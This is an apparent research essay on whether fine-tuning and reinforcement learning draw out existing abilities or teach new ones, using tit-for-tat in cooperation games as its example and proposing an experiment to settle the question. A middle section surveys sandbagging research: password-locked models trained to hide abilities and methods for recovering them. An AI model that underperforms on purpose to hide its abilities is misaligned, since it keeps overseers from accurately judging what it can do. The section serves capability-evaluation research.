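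A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Training typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one of them succeeds, the estimated success rate is 12.5%, which implies a pass@256 of almost 100%. More training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so the model loses rare solutions to other problems. When Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts, they found that training made some of them solvable, but the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems.

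They then trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, and its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the untrained model's. Since every attempt in these updates was wrong, the training could only penalize wrong answers. The model improved without any rewarded solution to copy, which fits elicitation at least as well as teaching. Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, because a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

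*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses are mainly on problems the untrained model rarely solves. Training can settle on a wrong approach before the model has sampled a right one. Similarly, a model that sometimes reciprocated before training could learn to cooperate with everyone and stop reciprocating.

Other researchers have deliberately trained models to do more than the untrained model can. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 by having a teacher guide the model on problems near or beyond its limit, then reinforcing what it learned. The teacher supplied new information, so the result agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two sides by dividing training into two stages. According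 to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), most researchers now think the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how well the model already does. It selects among solutions where the model already succeeds, and it may produce new behavior where the model is close to succeeding.

The most detailed answer comes from Zhang, Lu and colleagues (October 2026). In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, they studied a model whose score on 120 competition problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with reinforcement learning. They had the original model write the solutions, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and raised the score to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, produced 35% of the gain.

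| What the untrained model received | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% |
| The opening word "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, then its own preferred token wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% |
| The trained model's preferred token wherever they disagreed | 18.4% |
| *Trained model, for comparison* | 19.3% |

*Average scores on a single attempt, from Zhang and colleagues.*

The untrained model could evidently write most of a better solution, but the trained model had to supply many of the choices that improved it. One could use the same method on Mistral-7B by inserting the adapted model's preferred tokens into the original model's reasoning. If the original model then cooperated only when the inserted tokens included the final move, the adapter's new style of reasoning would have contributed little to the cooperation.

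### What counts as one sample of cooperation?

Guessing often produces a reciprocal move, though it rarely produces a correct answer to a competition problem. A player that chooses moves by coin toss makes the same move as a tit-for-tat player half the time. Suppose a test consists of an opening move and one response to each of the four possible outcomes of a round. This player matches tit-for-tat on all five decisions in one attempt out of 32 on average. It therefore has a 99.97% chance of passing the test under pass@256, which requires only one success in 256 attempts, even though it ignores the other player's moves.

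*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) criticizes pass@k for ignoring reliability and proposes counting the problems a model solves at or above a chosen success rate. In a two-move game, that rate would have to be well above chance. A simpler check is whether the model already reciprocates without fine-tuning, as GPT-4o did before Lu and colleagues trained it.

The result also depends on whether one counts moves or games. With 80 visible rounds, untrained Mistral-7B cooperated in 85% of its decisions in the prisoner's dilemma. If those decisions were independent, two copies would complete ten rounds without a defection only about 4% of the time. After training, they cooperated in every round. The adapter's effect is therefore modest when measured by the share of cooperative moves, but much larger when measured by the share of games without a defection.

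In the traveler's dilemma, the untrained model made the cooperative claim in 16.6% of its decisions, below the 25% expected from picking among the four claims at random. By this criterion, the model could produce the cooperative claim but showed no inclination towards it.

Sampling also requires some randomness in the answers. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 always give its most likely answer, so a model with a 49% chance of forgiving would have looked the same as one with no chance. The sentence about mistakes may have needed to raise the chance of forgiving only slightly.

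### Thirty-two strategies in five bits

Nobody seems to have published an EDL measurement for a cooperation game, so this paragraph argues what one would show. A player that remembers only the previous round and never randomizes can follow any of 16 rules after the opening move. The two possible opening moves double that to 32 (2⁵) strategies, so specifying one takes five bits, one for each decision.

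| Strategy | Opening | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |
| Reverse tit-for-tat | D | D | C | D | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |

*Six of the 32 strategies. C means cooperate and D means defect. Grim trigger fits this form only in games without errors.*

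Suppose an ideal learner, which needs to see each of the five decisions only once, trains on examples of tit-for-tat. If it initially gives both moves equal probability, each label supplies 1 bit and the whole strategy takes 5 bits. If it already gives the tit-for-tat move a 90% probability in every situation, the total is 0.8 bits. If it gives that move only 10%, and so strongly favours the opposite move, the total is 16.6 bits.

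So even a model strongly inclined against tit-for-tat could learn it from five labels, with fewer than 17 bits. In most tasks that researchers have studied with EDL, so few bits would be a sign of elicitation. Donoway and colleagues explain that a few bits can be enough when a model is choosing among a small set of things it already knows how to do, because one example can single out the right one. In a two-move game with a short memory, the set is small for every player, including one that has never encountered reciprocity.

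Training GPT-4o to be selfish illustrates the problem. Before training, GPT-4o returned cooperation 98% of the time, so one demonstration of opening with cooperation and then defecting whatever the partner does would carry about 5.7 bits of information, almost all of it from the refusal to return cooperation. A demonstration of reciprocity would carry 0.1 bits. Lu and colleagues' examples varied the payoffs, so their actual runs must have involved more information than this. But the selfish rule alone, like reciprocity, takes few enough bits to look elicited, even though the model almost always returned cooperation before training.

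The difference between 0.1 and 5.7 bits reflects how strongly GPT-4o leaned towards each rule before training. One can also find this out by sampling from the model, without training it.

Needing only a few examples would still suggest that the model could already find the last round in the record and tell the four outcomes apart, because a model that couldn't would need many more. Comparing this number with the number of examples needed to teach an arbitrary strategy would help show whether the model also favored reciprocity.

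The shape of the EDL curve is unlikely to help either. Donoway and colleagues analyze a simple case in which a learner must see K separate concepts, drawn at random, to master a task. EDL per example peaks after about 1.8 × K examples. With five decisions to learn, the peak would come after about nine examples, so the rise that indicates teaching would end almost as soon as training began.

Adding forgiveness takes only a little more information. Generous tit-for-tat isn't among the 32 strategies because it forgives at random. Specifying how often it forgives, to the nearest 5%, means choosing among 21 values, which takes another 4.4 bits.

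### Rounds and reasoning traces

Measuring EDL on games also requires deciding which examples to use and which text to score. The theory assumes that training examples are independent, but rounds of the same game are not. If two players have cooperated for 80 rounds, a model can predict the next move by copying the pattern in its prompt, so its loss on that move is low even if fine-tuning has taught it nothing. It would be cleaner to use one decision from each of many separate games, preferably with scripted histories that cover all four outcomes equally often. The final test examples should also come from games not used in training, because later rounds of a training game would be too easy to predict.

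Liu and colleagues' training loss covers the whole reasoning trace, so a bit count based on it would mostly measure how well the model learned to imitate the style. If training reduced the loss by a tenth of a bit per token, the total for a 300-token trace would be 30 bits, while a choice between two equally likely moves carries only one bit. Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer, so that learning the format doesn't count as learning the skill.

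That advice works poorly for these traces because the reasoning usually reveals the move before the last line, so even the untrained model would predict the move almost perfectly. The count would be close to zero whatever the adapter had taught. A better method would be to have the model write its own reasoning many times for the same situation, use the share of attempts that end in the right move as that move's probability, and calculate the loss from it. Repeating this before each training step would take a lot of compute, but a few hundred situations with short histories might be manageable.

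### Where a low count would mean more

The five-bit argument depends on how simple the game is. Piche and colleagues' game with ten hats, ten books and ten balls allows 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 possible proposals. Typically only one is cooperative, and which one depends on the values of the items. A random player finds it less than 0.1% of the time, and a few labels aren't enough to teach the rule to a model that doesn't already take the values into account. If Qwen-2.5-7B learned to reciprocate in that game from a few dozen bits, that would be good evidence that the model already had most of the ability.

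## Which control experiments separate eliciting from teaching?

Learning to reciprocate from ten examples suggests that a model already had the ability only if other things take more examples to learn. Researchers can compare the model with one that certainly has the ability, one that certainly lacks it, or a copy of itself trained on an equally simple strategy unrelated to reciprocity. The last comparison suits cooperation games best, because almost any strategy may be quick to learn in a game with only two possible moves. Similar comparisons exist for programming, story writing and grammar, but nobody seems to have made them for a cooperation game.

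### Abilities hidden on purpose

A password-locked model performs well only when its prompt contains a particular phrase. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained such models to imitate good answers when the phrase was present and a much weaker model's answers when it was absent. The phrase doesn't help with the task, so a model that answers well with the phrase has the ability. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without the phrase and measured how much of the ability returned.

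On tasks with long answers (writing programs, solving mathematics problems and explaining bugs in code), one good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a model learns less from a single letter than from a full answer and can memorize it more easily. A move in the prisoner's dilemma is also a single label, so a model that defects until it has trained on several hundred examples of tit-for-tat may have been able to play that strategy before training.

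Demonstrations from Llama-7B, which were often wrong, never brought the locked models to full performance, however many the researchers used. In the bug-explaining task, even good demonstrations didn't restore full performance. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers instead of demonstrating them. This restored most of the performance on programs and bug explanations, but it worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. Games with only two possible moves per turn largely avoid this problem, since even random moves are often right.

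*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of recovering abilities hidden by password-locking or circuit-breaking. Circuit-breaking also trains the model's internal representations to differ when the password is absent (*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, 2026). On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability in both kinds of model, while steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered what circuit-breaking had hidden. A model can therefore have an ability even if every prompt fails to bring it out.

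Fine-tuning can also improve models with no hidden abilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every locked model they tested, but it also raised the scores of some ordinary models, in one case by 10 percentage points on a science test. At tic-tac-toe, most models' scores rose to nearly 100%. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. A model trained on a cooperation game could likewise memorize a scripted partner's moves, so the test partners should follow scripts that weren't in the training data.

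### Why hidden abilities may be easier to restore

Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why their locked models may be unusually easy to unlock. The lock may be a simple rule that checks for the phrase, whereas a model that fails for other reasons may fail in more complicated ways. The researchers had also trained the models specifically to do the hidden task well, which probably made that behavior easy to bring back. The lock was sometimes fragile. On two of the four main tasks, fine-tuning the locked model on the weak model's poor answers slightly improved its performance.

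They tested one of these concerns with small models that applied a series of simple functions to numbers. Some models learned the task first and acquired the lock through later fine-tuning, while others had it from the start of training. Unlocking the second group took two to four times as much data, though the amount was still small.

The locked models were trained to reciprocate and then to hide that ability, whereas whatever ability an ordinary defecting model has probably comes from scattered text about people and games. The locked models therefore show how quickly elicitation can work under favorable conditions, and slower learning in an ordinary model doesn't prove that fine-tuning taught it to reciprocate.

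### What fine-tuning leaves in place

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of small models that had learned to count letters. They fine-tuned a model to count the letter b in strings that often had exactly one more b than a. A model that could already count a's but had little practice counting b's could get these strings right by counting the a's and adding one.

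When Jain and colleagues used a low learning rate, models with little practice appeared to lose the ability to count a's, but removing 5 to 15 neurons restored it. A simple classifier could still read the number of a's from the models' internal states. They call this change a wrapper because it alters how the model uses an ability without removing it.

They also ran the kind of control experiment that cooperation research needs. They trained small language models to write stories with plot twists, then to stop, and then to write twists again. A control model had never seen stories with twists in pretraining. The table shows the two cases in which the retrained model and the control started at the same level.

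| Model | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained away, higher learning rate | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Twists trained away, lower learning rate | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| No twists in pretraining | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

*Percentage of stories with a twist, from Jain and colleagues.*

All three models ended at about the same level, so the final scores don't show which of them had the ability before. Only the speed of learning separates them. The individual figures are rough, because nearly all of them match multiples of 1/16 and so probably come from 16 stories each. But the researchers also measured loss and found the same difference, since the control never reached the retrained models' loss.

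According to *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a dominant view now is that fine-tuning mostly brings out existing abilities. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) supports this view with a task in which a model predicts which name completes a sentence. Fine-tuning strengthened the model's existing mechanisms and copied them into new components, but added no new kind of mechanism.

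Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that such studies chose tasks the models already did well. They fine-tuned models on arithmetic tasks they initially did badly. The components stayed largely the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. Reconnecting existing components could count as either eliciting or teaching, so this result weakens the idea that fine-tuning adds only a thin wrapper, but it doesn't show that the ability was new.

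Training on reasoning may change models more deeply. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) finds that this training reorganizes a model's internal dynamics as a whole. Transplanting these dynamics into the original models improved their answers to hard problems, so the originals evidently already had much of what they needed to solve them. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) finds that models trained with rewards learn something fundamentally different from models trained on another model's reasoning. Results from one kind of training may therefore not apply to the other.

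### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addresses a similar problem with probes. A probe could label words as nouns, verbs and so on with 97% accuracy from the internal states of ELMo, an older language model. Either those states already encoded the grammatical categories, or the probe had learned to identify them during its own training.

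Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo had not been trained on these labels, so a probe could learn them only by memorizing which label went with which word. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
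|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

*Accuracy in percent, from Hewitt and Liang.*

The three probes do equally well on the real labels, but the 1,000-unit probe also learns most of the random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Using a smaller probe or less training data raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy. By analogy, researchers should try several adapter sizes and amounts of data to see which make reciprocity easy to learn but an arbitrary strategy hard.

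Researchers still use control tasks, as in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), but the method has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that memorizing random labels is a trivial task, unlike anything in natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that the model's internal states, and not just the probe, may contribute to success on the control task, and tests this by repeating the experiment on a model with random weights. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures information in bits, much as Donoway and colleagues later did for fine-tuning. To address the first two objections in games, researchers could choose control strategies as orderly as tit-for-tat and repeat the comparison on a weaker model.

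### Strategies to compare with tit-for-tat

Of the 16 rules open to a player that remembers only the last round, six cooperate after exactly two of the four possible outcomes.

| Rule | Cooperates after rounds in which |
|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | The partner cooperated |
| Reverse tit-for-tat | The partner defected |
| Repeat | The player cooperated |
| Switch | The player defected |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Both made the same move |
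| Reverse of win-stay, lose-shift | The two made different moves |

If the training data cover the four outcomes equally often, half the correct answers are cooperative under each of these six rules, so a general reluctance to cooperate can't make tit-for-tat harder to learn than the others. For example, if the model initially cooperates 10% of the time after every outcome, one example of each outcome carries 2 × 3.32 + 2 × 0.15 = 6.9 bits of information under every rule.

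*Repeat* is the closest match for tit-for-tat, because both rules copy a move from the last round. Language models may find copying easier than checking whether two moves match, so they could learn tit-for-tat faster than the last two rules for reasons unrelated to reciprocity. *Reverse tit-for-tat* also depends on the partner's last move but prescribes the opposite response. If a model learns tit-for-tat much faster than either repeat or reverse tit-for-tat, it probably already favored reciprocity in some way.

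The researcher should also measure how often the model follows each rule before training. The commercial models that Han and colleagues tested mostly repeated their own last move, so *repeat* would start at a higher rate than the other rules.

Constant defection is a poor control for a model that already defects. In the case above, one example of each outcome carries only 0.6 bits, compared with 13.3 for constant cooperation. A fairer test is to take a similar model that already reciprocates 90% of the time and train it to defect. This requires changing two of the four replies and carries 6.9 bits, the same as training the first model to reciprocate. If the second model learns to defect as fast as the first learns to reciprocate, the speed of learning is weak evidence of what either model was inclined to do.

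### A proposed experiment

The design proposed below combines published methods, and nobody appears to have run it. OLMo-3-7B is a suitable model. Liu and colleagues tested it at three stages of training in *CoopShift*, and it rarely contributed in the public-goods game at any of them, although its pretrained version seemed to understand some payoffs.

Before any fine-tuning, the researcher would check that the model can state the payoffs and the partner's last move, then have the versions from all three training stages play against scripted partners. If an earlier version reciprocates and the final one doesn't, that would be direct evidence that the final model might still have the ability to reciprocate. Liu and colleagues found that differences between stages depend on the payoffs and the history length, so these tests should vary both.

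Each training example would be a single decision in a prisoner's dilemma, with a short scripted history and a 99% chance of another round. The untrained model would repeatedly write out its reasoning and choose a move, and the researcher would keep the answers whose moves fit the target rule. If the model cooperates 10% of the time, collecting 512 cooperative answers would take about 5,000 attempts. A second set of examples would come from a stronger model.

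Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define elicitation as increasing the frequency of behavior that the model can already produce in a practical number of attempts. On this view, the source of the training examples matters, not whether the training uses demonstrations or rewards. The adapter trained on public-goods reasoning may have learned arguments from larger models, which training on the model's own answers avoids.

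Choosing which of a model's answers to train on adds information. For example, a researcher could teach reverse tit-for-tat to a model that moves at random by training it only on the moves that fit that strategy. The control strategies therefore need examples selected in the same way. Some runs should also train on the moves alone, because the reasoning that accompanies tit-for-tat may be more coherent than the reasoning for the control strategies.

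**Amounts of training.** The researcher would train the model on eight rules (the six above, plus constant cooperation and constant defection), using 4, 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 examples and adapters of rank 1, 4 or 16. Five repetitions of each combination would make 600 runs, most of them short. Each run would get the same number of updates. The main result would be how many examples the model needs to follow the rule in 90% of new situations after each of the four outcomes.

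One control would train an adapter on the same amount of text, using the model's answers to questions unrelated to games. Greenblatt and colleagues' result with poor answers shows why this is necessary, since almost any training may disturb a fragile habit. A second control would use an early pretraining checkpoint, which has as many weights as the finished pretrained model but should be weaker. Those two can be compared fairly because neither has been through post-training. Finally, a password-locked copy that reciprocates only when given the password would show how fast the model recovers an ability it certainly has.

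The trained models would play a constant defector, partners that defect on new schedules, a partner that defects once and then returns to cooperation, and copies of themselves with 5% errors, since self-play without errors would reveal little. Some models may treat all these partners alike. In *SODE*, the reasoning model Olmo scored 0.02 on a measure of how much its play changed between kinds of opponent, compared with 0.53 for Qwen3-8B.

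Other tests would swap the labels and the order of the moves, and lower the chance of another round to 10%, where reciprocating is no longer advantageous. The models would also play two games they were not trained on, the public-goods game and Piche and colleagues' game of dividing hats, books and balls. With 200 decisions after each of the partner's two moves, the standard error of the reciprocity score would be at most about 5 percentage points.

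### How to read the results

| Part | Favors elicitation | Favors teaching | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control strategies | Tit-for-tat needs far fewer examples than *repeat* and *reverse tit-for-tat* | All the rules need many examples, including tit-for-tat | All the rules need only a few |
| Source of examples | The model's own answers work as well as a stronger model's | Only the stronger model's answers work | Own answers work, but equally well for every rule |
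| Data and adapter size | A few examples and a rank-1 adapter are enough for tit-for-tat but not for the controls | Nothing improves until the model has seen many examples | Slow, steady improvement, since each move carries little information |
| Neutral text | Cooperation returns and depends on the partner's moves | No result does | No change, or more cooperation with every partner |
| Weaker model | It learns tit-for-tat much more slowly than the finished model, but the controls about equally fast | It learns tit-for-tat just as fast | It learns everything slowly |
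| Password-locked copy | The main model learns as fast as the copy | It is much slower, and no faster on tit-for-tat than on the controls | It is slower than the copy but faster on tit-for-tat than on the controls |
| Partners that defect or err | The model forgives errors more than its examples did, but still resists a constant defector | It gives only the replies in its examples | It cooperates with everyone |
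| Changed labels and payoffs | It follows the new meanings and cooperates less when the game will probably end | It keeps choosing the trained label | It follows the new labels but ignores the chance of another round |
| Untrained games | It reciprocates in the item-dividing game | It reciprocates only in the trained game | It is generous to every partner |

Several results in the "teaching" column are weak evidence that the ability was absent. A model that could already reciprocate might still learn a shortcut from examples with fixed labels, and then fail when the labels change. The researcher should then repeat the training with labels and payoffs that vary across examples. A model that still picks the wrong moves after that is more likely to have lacked the ability.

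The baseline for the test with errors is two strict tit-for-tat players, who cooperate half the time in the long run at a 5% error rate. If trained copies cooperate 80% of the time and still defect against a constant defector, they are more forgiving than the examples they were trained on. The extra forgiveness must have come from something other than the chosen rule, most likely the original model.

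Success in the item-dividing game also needs a control. Examples from the prisoner's dilemma contain nothing about hats or books, so a model that answers generous proposals with generous ones must already have been able to recognize generosity. But an adapter trained on reverse tit-for-tat might transfer equally well and make the model reward greedy proposals. Both adapters would then rely on the same latent ability to recognize cooperation, and neither would reveal a prior inclination to reciprocate. If only tit-for-tat transfers, the model probably had a connected idea of reciprocity that a few examples could bring out.

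Comparing the finished pretrained model with a weaker early checkpoint can change how we interpret the main result. Suppose the finished model needs 16 examples to learn tit-for-tat and 256 to learn *repeat*. If the early checkpoint needs 256 for each, something the model learned later in pretraining made reciprocity easier to learn, as we would expect if fine-tuning elicits an existing ability. If the early checkpoint also needs 16 and 256, it may already have had the ability, or the prompt may make the partner's move easier to copy than the player's own. Swapping the order in which the prompt lists the two players' moves would help distinguish these explanations.
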